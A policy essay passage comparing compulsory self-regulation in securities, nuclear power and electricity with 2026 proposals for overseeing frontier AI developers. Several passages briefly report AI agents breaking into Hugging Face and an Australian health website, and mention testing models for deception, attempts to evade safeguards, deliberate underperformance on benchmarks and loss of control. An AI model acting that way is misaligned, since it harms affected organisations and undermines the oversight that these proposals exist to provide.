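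The same temptation returned half a century later. Dealers on Nasdaq, the market the NASD then owned, quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC brought proceedings against the NASD over collusion among the dealers, and criticised its regulatory staff's lack of independence from the running of Nasdaq. The scandal led the SEC to require more public seats on the board, and today it requires a majority of independent directors, according to Thomas.

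Inspections have also missed many violations. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (1986) reported that when the SEC checked examinations by the NASD and the exchanges, it found hundreds of violations that the examiners had missed. Bernard Madoff, who confessed in 2008 to the largest known investment fraud, had been chairman of Nasdaq and ran a brokerage that belonged to FINRA. The fraud was in his advisory business, which FINRA had no power to examine. The SEC could examine it, but also missed the fraud despite repeated warnings.

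The 1963 study concluded that the NASD had made real progress, but mostly when the SEC or Congress was about to act. An industry body seems to need a supervisor that is able and willing to intervene. Nobody knows whether compulsory membership made investors safer than direct regulation would have, because the two systems were never run side by side on similar firms. SECO came closest to such a comparison, but its firms had chosen it and differed from the others.

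### Nuclear power: insurers and peers

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. Operators there had made a similar mistake and caught it in time, but the lesson never reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

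A presidential commission blamed poor training and management as well as faulty equipment, and urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence and inspect its own plants. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. All 55 or so companies that owned or were building nuclear plants joined.

No law required the utilities to join. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that they joined because their executives believed another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against nuclear power and close everyone else's reactors too. The participation game has the same structure, but a utility had much more to lose than the firms in that example because it had billions of dollars invested in reactors that it could not move or use for anything else.

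Every two years or so, INPO sends each plant a team of about 20 people, including its own staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities. They spend roughly two weeks watching operators, reading maintenance records and interviewing staff, and then give the managers a detailed report. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Members pay dues based on how many nuclear sites and reactors they own, and the companies that lend experts also bear part of the cost.

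In its early years INPO had trouble getting some utilities to act on its reports. Plant managers received them, but the managers' superiors often took little notice. In the mid-1980s INPO's president, Zack Pate, began taking the results to the chief executives. At a private annual meeting he showed them every plant's rating, with the company's name beside it. An executive whose plant had done badly sat among colleagues who knew that his failure could put them out of business. Rees argues that this peer pressure was INPO's most effective tool.

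Insurance made INPO membership hard for American nuclear utilities to refuse. The utilities jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants and the cost of buying replacement electricity during a long shutdown. NEIL requires its policyholders to belong to INPO and takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, requires each owner to hold about $1 billion of property insurance to pay for cleaning up after an accident. A utility that left INPO would therefore risk losing its insurance, and without insurance it could be in breach of its licence. This is the third degree of compulsion, backed indirectly by law.

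NEIL's owners had good reason to care about the ratings, because the policyholders in a mutual insurer pay for one another's accidents. A separate federal scheme makes the owners share liability for harm to the public.

The NRC could also shut a plant down, which INPO could not. The two bodies made each other's work easier. In 1985 the NRC held off writing its own rules on staff training because INPO was accrediting the plants' courses, though a federal court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required binding requirements. When INPO did a task well, the utilities might avoid government regulation of it.

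### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of these arrangements. INPO had criticised its operation for years, and its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, had promised improvements but achieved little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Investigators later found that some had also played video games and read magazines on duty.

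INPO went much further in January 1988, when Pate sent the company's leaders a scathing letter calling the plant an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation. He blamed senior management and said he saw no sign of real change. Within weeks the company's president resigned and its chairman announced his early retirement. Later that year the NRC fined the company $1.25 million, the agency's largest penalty up to that time. Peach Bottom restarted in 1989 under new management.

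This case offers evidence both for and against peer pressure. INPO helped to force out the leaders of a large company, which few government inspectors have done. But it had known about the problems for years, and the executives left only after the NRC had closed the plant and the shutdown was costing the company a lot of money. Rees stresses how much INPO's influence depended on the NRC's backing. Without the threat of NRC action, the company might have gone on promising improvements.

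INPO would not have told the public most of this, because it keeps its plant reports confidential. It argues that people would stop speaking frankly to evaluators if their words could appear in a newspaper. A campaign group sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. The decision protected candour but left outsiders with few ways to judge INPO's work for themselves.

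### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors ran far better after INPO was created. They produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and the figure has stayed around 90% since. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which put stress on equipment and often follow a mistake, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the end of the century. No American commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island.

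It is very hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every utility joined at about the same time, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after the accident, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger financial reason to keep their reactors running. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) linked a 10% improvement in reactors' operating performance to this change and to the sale of plants to larger companies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not get worse at these plants and may have improved. These changes can explain only the later gains, since most of the fall in shutdowns came earlier.

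Rees relied largely on interviews and industry documents, which are good evidence of how INPO pressured utilities but weaker evidence of how many accidents it prevented.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through its steel lid. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water inside. The leak had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant, and a second inspector adds little if it looks at the same things and trusts the same managers as the first.

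### Electricity: from voluntary to mandatory

Electricity companies in the eastern United States and Canada share one grid, and a failure in one company's area can spread to the others within seconds. After a blackout left 30 million people without power in 1965, the companies formed what became the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968. It wrote standards for running the grid safely, but could not fine anyone who ignored them.

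On 14 August 2003 several of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had failed to trim. A software fault had silenced the alarms in its control room, so for more than an hour the operators did not understand that the grid was in trouble. The failure then spread across eight states and Ontario and left about 50 million people without power. Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

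A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and others had violated several of NERC's standards. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. NERC and much of the industry had asked Congress for binding standards since the late 1990s, because they expected companies in newly competitive electricity markets to cut corners. The Senate passed a bill in 2000, but the proposal then stalled in a wider dispute over energy policy. The blackout gave Congress a reason to enact the binding standards that much of the industry already wanted.

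The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify a single reliability organisation, and in 2006 FERC chose NERC. FERC approved 83 standards in 2007, and they became enforceable that June. A company could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, a limit that has since risen with inflation to more than $1.5 million.

Unlike FINRA, NERC does not require companies to become members. But companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid must register if they meet certain criteria, and must then follow the standards whether or not they are members. A firm therefore has little to gain by refusing to join.

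FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot write the standard itself. New standards normally need two-thirds support in a weighted vote of industry groups. NERC and its regional bodies then audit companies, investigate failures and propose penalties, which FERC can review.

The penalties have occasionally been large. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a 2008 blackout in its area. In 2019 NERC reported a $10 million settlement with a company that had committed 127 violations of cybersecurity standards. NERC withheld the company's name for fear of helping hackers, but journalists soon identified it as Duke Energy.

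Most violations were much less serious. In the early years NERC and its regional bodies had a backlog of thousands, many of them over missing documents. In 2011 NERC introduced a simpler process that let companies fix minor problems and report them without paying a penalty. Inspectors can easily spend too much time on missing signatures when the same rules also cover serious hazards, such as a power line hanging in a tree.

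NERC, whose own budget now exceeds $100 million a year, divides its costs among companies according to how much electricity they deliver. A utility that delivers 1% of the electricity pays about 1% of the total, and can usually pass the charge on to its customers. But a small utility also needs someone to read the standards, keep the records and prepare for audits, and that work does not shrink in proportion to its sales.

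### Letting small companies go

NERC at first registered local distribution companies with a peak demand of more than 25 megawatts, roughly enough for a small town. Many had little influence on the wider grid. Auditors spent time on their records, and the companies complained about paying consultants to prove they met standards written for much larger companies.

In 2015 FERC approved a new approach to registration based on risk, in which a company's effect on the grid mattered more than its size alone. The general threshold for distribution companies rose to 75 megawatts, and NERC stopped registering some types of business, including firms that only bought and sold power. Smaller distributors that took part in emergency schemes for cutting demand remained registered, but they had to follow only the standards relevant to that role.

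Regulators have since lowered the threshold for some power plants. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through electronic equipment, and after several disturbances many of them unexpectedly reduced their output at the same time. Many were too small to have to register, but together they could threaten the grid. In 2022 FERC ordered NERC to register more of them. Under the new criteria, many plants with a total capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (about 20 megawatts) had to register by May 2026.

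The grid came to depend more on small plants within a decade after small distributors were released from compulsory membership. An AI programme could face the same change if cheaper training methods let small companies build dangerous models. A membership threshold would then be much harder to correct if it were set in statute than if a supervised body could revise it.

### Have mandatory standards prevented blackouts?

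The eastern grid has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003, but this is only weak evidence that the standards worked. The blackouts of 1965 and 2003 were 38 years apart. If blackouts that large occurred at random once every 38 years on average, the chance of avoiding one between June 2007 and December 2026 would be about 60% even if the standards had achieved nothing. Companies have also installed better monitoring equipment since 2003, some of it with government money.

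In February 2011 cold weather disabled many power plants in Texas. Staff from the federal government and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) recommended that owners protect their equipment against freezing. NERC issued guidance but did not make the precautions mandatory. In February 2021 a worse storm froze many plants again. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. An inquiry found that many owners had not followed the earlier advice. NERC's first mandatory standard on preparing plants for cold took effect in April 2023.

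A compulsory programme had been in force throughout those twelve years, but it did not cover the precaution that mattered. The case suggests that voluntary guidance was too weak, and that a compulsory programme can be slow to adopt the requirements it needs, especially when the companies that would have to pay for them vote on the standards.

### What the schemes had in common

In securities dealing, nuclear power and electricity transmission, a disaster hurt firms that had done nothing to cause it. The stock market crash discredited honest dealers, the Three Mile Island accident threatened well-run reactors, and power lines touching untrimmed trees in Ohio led to a blackout that reached New York. Careful firms therefore had a selfish reason to want control over careless ones.

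Most of the industry also supported compulsion in these cases. The NASD helped to abolish SECO, nuclear utilities created INPO, and NERC lobbied for its own enforcement powers. Governments rarely had to force an unwilling majority to join. They compelled a minority, or gave an existing body the powers it lacked. The brokers' code of 1934 also had legal force but survived for barely a year, so looking only at schemes that lasted may make compulsion seem easier than it is.

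A government agency backed each body and could act when the industry did not. Members funded the bodies, mostly in proportion to the size of their business. A firm that left the programme generally had to leave the industry too, because brokers need customers, reactors need licences and power lines can't be moved abroad.

### How AI developers differ

Thomas estimates that an American AI body would have about a dozen members, while FINRA has 3,200 and NERC has more than a thousand registered companies. He sees advantages in the smaller number, because the public and a supervising agency could watch each developer closely, and misconduct like Madoff's could not go unnoticed among thousands of firms. He also recognises that each member would be more powerful. If FINRA expels a brokerage, its customers will find another within a week. If an AI body expelled one of the largest developers, millions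 of users and thousands of businesses could lose a service they rely on, so the threat of expulsion might not be credible. Incident reports would also be difficult to keep anonymous, because engineers at rival companies could probably guess whose model was involved.

INPO's chief executives are a closer match in number, but their companies did not compete with one another. In the 1980s most utilities sold electricity to captive local customers, so a utility lost no sales by teaching its neighbour to run a reactor better. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended an INPO for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies would worry about revealing valuable information to competitors. AI developers have even more reason to worry about evaluators on loan from rivals, because a developer's training methods are among the most valuable things it owns. An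 AI body could instead hire permanent inspectors and bar them from working for a developer for some years after they leave, but it would lose some of the up-to-date expertise that makes INPO's teams useful.

AI also has no equivalent of NEIL, the insurer owned by nuclear utilities. An insurer owned by AI developers could make membership a condition of cover, but this would work only if the developers needed the insurance. The NRC requires nuclear utilities to buy it. Without a similar requirement, a developer with tens of billions of dollars in the bank might choose not to insure.

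AI also changes faster than nuclear power. A reactor can run for 60 years on much the same design, so INPO's lessons stay useful for a long time, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. FINRA can change its rules faster than NERC. Thomas reports that FINRA's minor rule changes take effect immediately, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, and that a major revision often takes a few months. An AI body would need to be at least that quick, because a rule delayed by twelve years, as NERC's was on cold weather, would come too late to be useful.

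Foreign rivals also matter more in AI. Canada and the United States could agree on grid standards because a failure on either side of the border can cause blackouts on the other. Chinese AI developers compete with American ones, and some publish models that anyone can download. Congress can require a foreign company to join before it sells to American businesses, but it can't easily stop people from running a model already on their own computers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is digital and hard to detect, has uses throughout the economy and is developing in unpredictable ways. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful, partly because it helps identify policies that are unlikely to work for AI. One of these works, by Ding, examined American cooperation on nuclear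 safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex a safety technology was, the more trust the two sides needed to share it, because each risked exposing sensitive information.

Experts disagree about AI's dangers far more than engineers disagree about blackouts. NERC can count the hours customers go without power, and INPO can count emergency shutdowns. An AI body could count jailbreaks or failed tests, but nobody yet knows how well those figures predict a catastrophe, so its inspectors would have to rate companies before anyone had agreed on what a good rating should mean.

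## Compulsory programmes proposed for AI developers

Most proposals for compulsory programmes for AI developers date from 2026. In some, the companies would pay for a common body that tests all their models, much as brokers pay for FINRA. In others, each company would have its own legal duties, and outsiders would check whether it had met them.

### Two bodies modelled on FINRA

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis called for an American standards body that would test the most capable models before release. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so the testing would apply to his own company. Testers would check whether models help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and would look for signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would take part in tests that affect national security.

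Industry would provide most of the money, since the body would have to hire leading researchers and pay for a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis does not specify how many seats, if any, would go to the companies that pay. He wants the body to have federal oversight, unlike the one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

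A company would have to take part if its model scored above a threshold on a set of benchmarks, which the body would choose and regularly update. Weaker models, such as those of most startups and universities, would be exempt. Most other proposals base the threshold on computing power or money. A threshold based on ability would catch a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. But nobody knows whether a company is covered until someone runs the benchmarks, and a company that wanted to stay out could train its model to do badly on them. Hassabis expects companies to want to be covered, because he thinks the label "Frontier Lab" would carry prestige.

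At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, including foreign models and open ones, which anyone can download. The voluntary phase would let testers make early mistakes while no product launch depended on the results. But the plan does not specify who would decide that the tests were reliable enough, and a company that expected to fail would have good reason to keep disputing their reliability.

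The companies would help to write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the danger became serious enough. Competitors would then decide together how fast to develop their products, a much bigger commitment than sharing a test.

Thomas would turn the Frontier Model Forum into a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) and skip the voluntary phase. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join. He prefers a new agency to an existing one such as the Federal Trade Commission, which would bring political baggage. Members' fees would fund the SRO, which could offer market salaries, as government agencies usually can't.

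Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. If there were 12 members and the agency required an independent majority, as the SEC does at FINRA, the board would need at least 13 independent directors. A board of 25 might be slow to act, but if the companies had a majority, they could outvote the independent directors on rules about their own products. Companies would also lend safety researchers to the committees that write the technical rules.

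In Thomas's example of such a rule, a developer whose model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were bad, the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. The SRO could suspend the model and fine a developer that released it anyway, and in an extreme case could bar the company from operating. If the SRO failed to act, the supervising agency could go to court itself. Thomas wants the agency to have final authority partly for constitutional reasons, since American courts limit how much public power Congress can give a private body.

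His main argument for compulsion is that careful companies currently lose business to careless ones. He points to Anthropic, which in 2026 weakened a safety promise about new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. If every developer had to meet the same standard, none would lose customers by meeting it. A statute would also protect the members from antitrust suits, which competitors risk when they agree to delay their products.

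This argument applies only to the safety measures that the rules require. Companies would still compete on everything else, including how quickly they could get through the tests, and a developer not covered by the law could carry on as before.

### Tests run by the government

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed, which could include the model's code and weights. A developer that did not take part could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

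Under this bill, a company has to submit to the tests but could still sell a model that did badly on them. Within about a year, the department would use the results to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill puts no levy on developers, so taxpayers would pay for the programme.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Like all bills in the present Congress, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

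Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a newer House bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before releasing or substantially changing them. The agency would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.

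If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That protects companies from a slow agency, but an agency with too few experts could let models through untested. Gottheimer thinks the work must stay with the government because private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. His argument counts against an industry body like the one Hassabis proposes only if that body worked without the federal agencies.

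Both bills involve a common tester that the developers would neither fund nor help to run. A company worried about competitors seeing its secrets might find this easier to accept than an SRO, but one worried about the government seeing them would not.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It has three tiers of duties, and revenue and AI spending determine which companies belong in the upper two.

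The lowest tier covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer must publish a report with each new model, describing its intended uses and the results of any tests for catastrophic risk. It must also tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours about a serious safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model. If people are in immediate danger, the developer must inform a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

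Companies in the middle tier must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every year they must hire an independent auditor to check that they have done so. They must register with the department and, roughly every three months, send it a summary of the risks from using their own models internally. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it.

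The largest companies would also have to hire an IVO, a private verifier that the department would license. The auditor checks whether a company has kept to its plan, so a company with a weak plan could easily pass. The IVO judges whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough.

An IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge whether the fixes were adequate. The public would get a redacted version of the report.

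An IVO must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. For example, a model might speed up the search for new medicines but have a small chance of helping someone make a biological weapon. The IVO would have to estimate both effects and weigh them against each other, but there is no accepted way to do either. Each IVO would propose its own methods when applying for a licence, so two IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same model.

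To keep IVOs honest, the bill requires the department to revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by the IVO. An IVO could still lose its whole business over one bad assessment, so it might protect itself by recommending a long list of fixes, many of them unnecessary.

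### Penalties and emergency orders

A developer that broke its reporting or audit duties, or a very large developer that refused to hire an IVO, would face a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The federal Attorney General, and state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the companies' reports, could bring the case and also ask a court to order the company to comply.

Companies in the upper two tiers could not legally develop or operate a frontier model without registering. The specific fine for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A company that spends billions on AI could easily afford that, so a court order would be the more serious threat.

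The strongest power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within the first ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

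Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order had replaced it, except by claiming that the law was unconstitutional. It could therefore lose a product for weeks before any judge considered the evidence. In return, the Act would prevent every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. Developers would know who could issue an order and how long it could last.

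The department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. As training costs fall, it could exempt more companies from the duties, but extending the duties to smaller developers, as the electricity regulators did with small power plants, would require a new law.

### The revision of November 2026

By September the FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could join a larger package for a vote in December. By then the bill's two main authors had begun working from different versions.

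Their disagreement concerns state law. The original bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits and verification, or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a broader limit, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

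On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would make federal law a minimum and let states keep more protective laws. She had not released the bill's text by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting. It would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats may not need his support after January, when they will have large majorities in both chambers, though President Trump could still veto a bill.

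Ted Lieu, the Democrat whose Kill Switch bill the Broadband Breakfast article describes, will have a say in what Congress considers next because his party has elected him to its House leadership. His bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. He and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That break-in began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill may not cover a similar one, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. The FRONTIER Act makes a loss of control reportable with no exception for tests, but it doesn't define "loss of control".

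### Illinois and Australia

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that Illinois's law, SB 315, requires a third-party audit, while California's and New York's laws do not. The governor had not yet signed it in June. Saxena reported that by September Trahan's office was listing Illinois among the states whose frontier safety laws would give way to the federal bill. Under Trahan's new outline, the Illinois law would survive if it protected people more than the federal rules did, but since both would require audits, somebody would have to decide which audits were stricter.

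Australia announced its plan on 10 November 2026. The government had just finished reviewing a case in which an OpenAI agent got into one of its health websites, and it considered the company's disclosure inadequate. The plan would cover frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), they would have to:

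- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards change

A new regulator would enforce these duties with help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government has not defined "frontier company" or set the penalties or starting date. It also has not said whether each company would choose its own independent evaluator or all of them would use the same one.

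The announcement did not mention limited use protections, which restrict how the authorities can use information that a company discloses voluntarily. A parliamentary committee had recommended extending them to AI companies. The government has accepted a separate recommendation from the review to explore similar protections, so the legislation may still include them. Without them, companies might report only what the law requires.

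### Which proposals are shared programmes

The table compares the five most developed proposals:

| | Who must take part | What firms share | Who runs it | Who pays | What happens to a firm that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Developers of models above a benchmark score | Tests, testers and funding | A standards body with federal oversight | Mostly industry | Nothing at first; later, no US deployment |
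| Thomas | Companies above set levels of computing, revenue or spending | Rules, tests and funding | The Frontier Model Forum, under a new agency | Members | Fines, suspension or a ban |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Tests and testers | Department of Energy | Taxpayers | No deployment; at least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, with more duties for larger companies | Very little | Department of Commerce and licensed IVOs | Each company pays for its own checks | Fines and court orders |
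| Australia | Frontier companies operating there | Undecided | A new regulator | Not announced | "Significant penalties" |

Only the plans of Hassabis and Thomas are fully shared programmes. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides common tests, but the companies would not help run them. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law impose separate duties on each developer and have outsiders check them, and Australia seems to be moving towards the same approach. Even the FRONTIER Act's registration fee would pay only for the register.

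Under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce would review every incident report that developers sent, but the bill does not require it to warn other developers. It would send Congress and the President an annual summary, with the incidents combined and the companies' names removed. A developer whose model had a fault that another company had already reported might learn nothing useful from the summary and could repeat the mistake, as happened after the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

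### Rewarding companies that join

Some proposals would reward companies for joining instead of punishing them for staying out. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, set out the best-known version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Governments would authorise private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and developers could choose whether to seek certification. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

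As Thomas describes the scheme, if one member's safety failure led the government to withdraw a body's authorisation, all its members would lose their legal protection, including the careful ones. This mild form of pooled liability would make each company want to join a body that policed its other members. Thomas doubts that the pressure would be strong enough, because the scheme also allows specialised bodies with few members. Peer pressure would be weak in a body with two members and absent in a body with one.

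California's SB 813 was still pending when Thomas analysed it in April 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, that version relied on IVOs, but it offered legal protection to developers that chose to be verified. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire an IVO and gives legal protection to the IVO. Thomas criticises SB 813 for giving companies no direct role in writing the standards, which he thinks would leave the commission short of expertise and slow to keep up with new models.

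His main objection is that an opt-in scheme can't bind the company that most needs binding, because a company willing to take risks can refuse the offer. The size of the reward affects that choice. Thomas makes a related point about lawsuits. A developer that caused a catastrophe would go bankrupt long before it had compensated all the victims, so it has little reason to worry about damage it could never pay for.

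Legal protection is less attractive to a company once the damage it could cause exceeds what it could pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Complete protection from lawsuits would be worth $100 million a year to it. If certification cost it $150 million a year in safety work and delays, it would stay out, even though joining might spare the public far more. A real company would also consider its reputation and the many smaller lawsuits that the protection might block.

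A government could offer a bigger reward for participating, but this would limit victims' right to compensation. If the certified companies then turned out to be unsafe, the people they harmed might be worse off than without the scheme.

Supporters of competing private bodies reply that nobody yet knows which safety standards work. A single compulsory body would probably apply one approach to everyone, and if that approach missed an important danger, every developer would miss it. Several bodies could try different methods, and developers and governments could compare the results. A company could also leave a body whose rules had become outdated. Thomas thinks an SRO could avoid freezing its standards by updating minor rules quickly. That would help if a test had become too easy, but probably less if the whole approach were mistaken, because the people who had built it would have to admit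 the mistake.

Comparing results would also take a long time if the danger were a rare catastrophe. A body with weak standards might look as successful as a strict one for years and attract more members because it was cheaper to join.

A government can require every developer to use a verifier and still have verifiers compete, by letting each developer choose its own. The FRONTIER Act would do this for the largest companies. They could no longer refuse to join, but they could still look for the most lenient verifier. Verifiers would also have very few customers. If there were only five or six, losing one could put a verifier out of business, which would make it harder for verifiers to deliver bad news. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

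## Whether being compelled makes people cooperate less

A company may resist a compulsory safety programme because it costs money, because managers take the order as an insult or a loss of freedom, or because the company had no say in the rules. These objections call for different remedies. A government can address the cost with a lower fee, a subsidy or an exemption for small firms. A subsidy won't satisfy managers who think the government is treating them as suspects, but they may respond better if the same rule applies to every developer and each company can choose how to meet it. A company that had no say may want a vote or a seat on the programme's board, even if the rules end up much the same.

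A company's public statements are a poor guide to its real reason for objecting, since an appeal to freedom sounds better than an appeal to profit. One way to find the real reason is to remove a grievance and see whether the company then joins. If the fifth company in the opening example still refused after the others had offered to pay its share, money was probably not the main obstacle. Economists have run similar tests in the laboratory, where they can change one condition at a time.

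### The hidden costs of control

For *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Kosfeld and Falk put students in pairs. One student, the agent, received 120 units of experimental money, and the other, the principal, received nothing. The agent could give up any amount, and the principal got double that amount. If the agent gave 40, for example, both ended up with 80. Before the agent decided, the principal could insist on a minimum gift or leave the agent free. A selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expected selfishness would insist on the minimum.

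When the principal imposed a minimum of 10 units, 57% of agents gave less than they did when left free, and the average gift fell by 5.5 units. The average fell by 12.9 units with a minimum of 5, and by 1.3 with a minimum of 20, which could easily have been chance. A higher minimum takes more from selfish agents, which makes up for what generous ones hold back. On these figures, a weak mandate is the worst kind because it offends people and obtains little from them.

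Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 subjects. Many agents again gave less under control, between 41% and 45% of them when the minimum was 10. But the principal usually lost less from these agents than the minimum brought in from the others.

The same researchers then ran a version with 228 subjects who received a flat fee whatever they chose, so generosity cost them nothing. The harm from control now clearly outweighed the benefit. People seem to resent control more when they have no money at stake, which is a reason to discount their predictions of how they would react to a mandate. For *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (2021), the economist Katrin Schmelz, one of the three, asked 4,799 Germans about measures against Covid-19, and they too had no money riding on their answers.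 Many said they would support vaccination less if the government enforced it, though few felt that way about masks. Those who trusted the government were less likely to object to enforcement.

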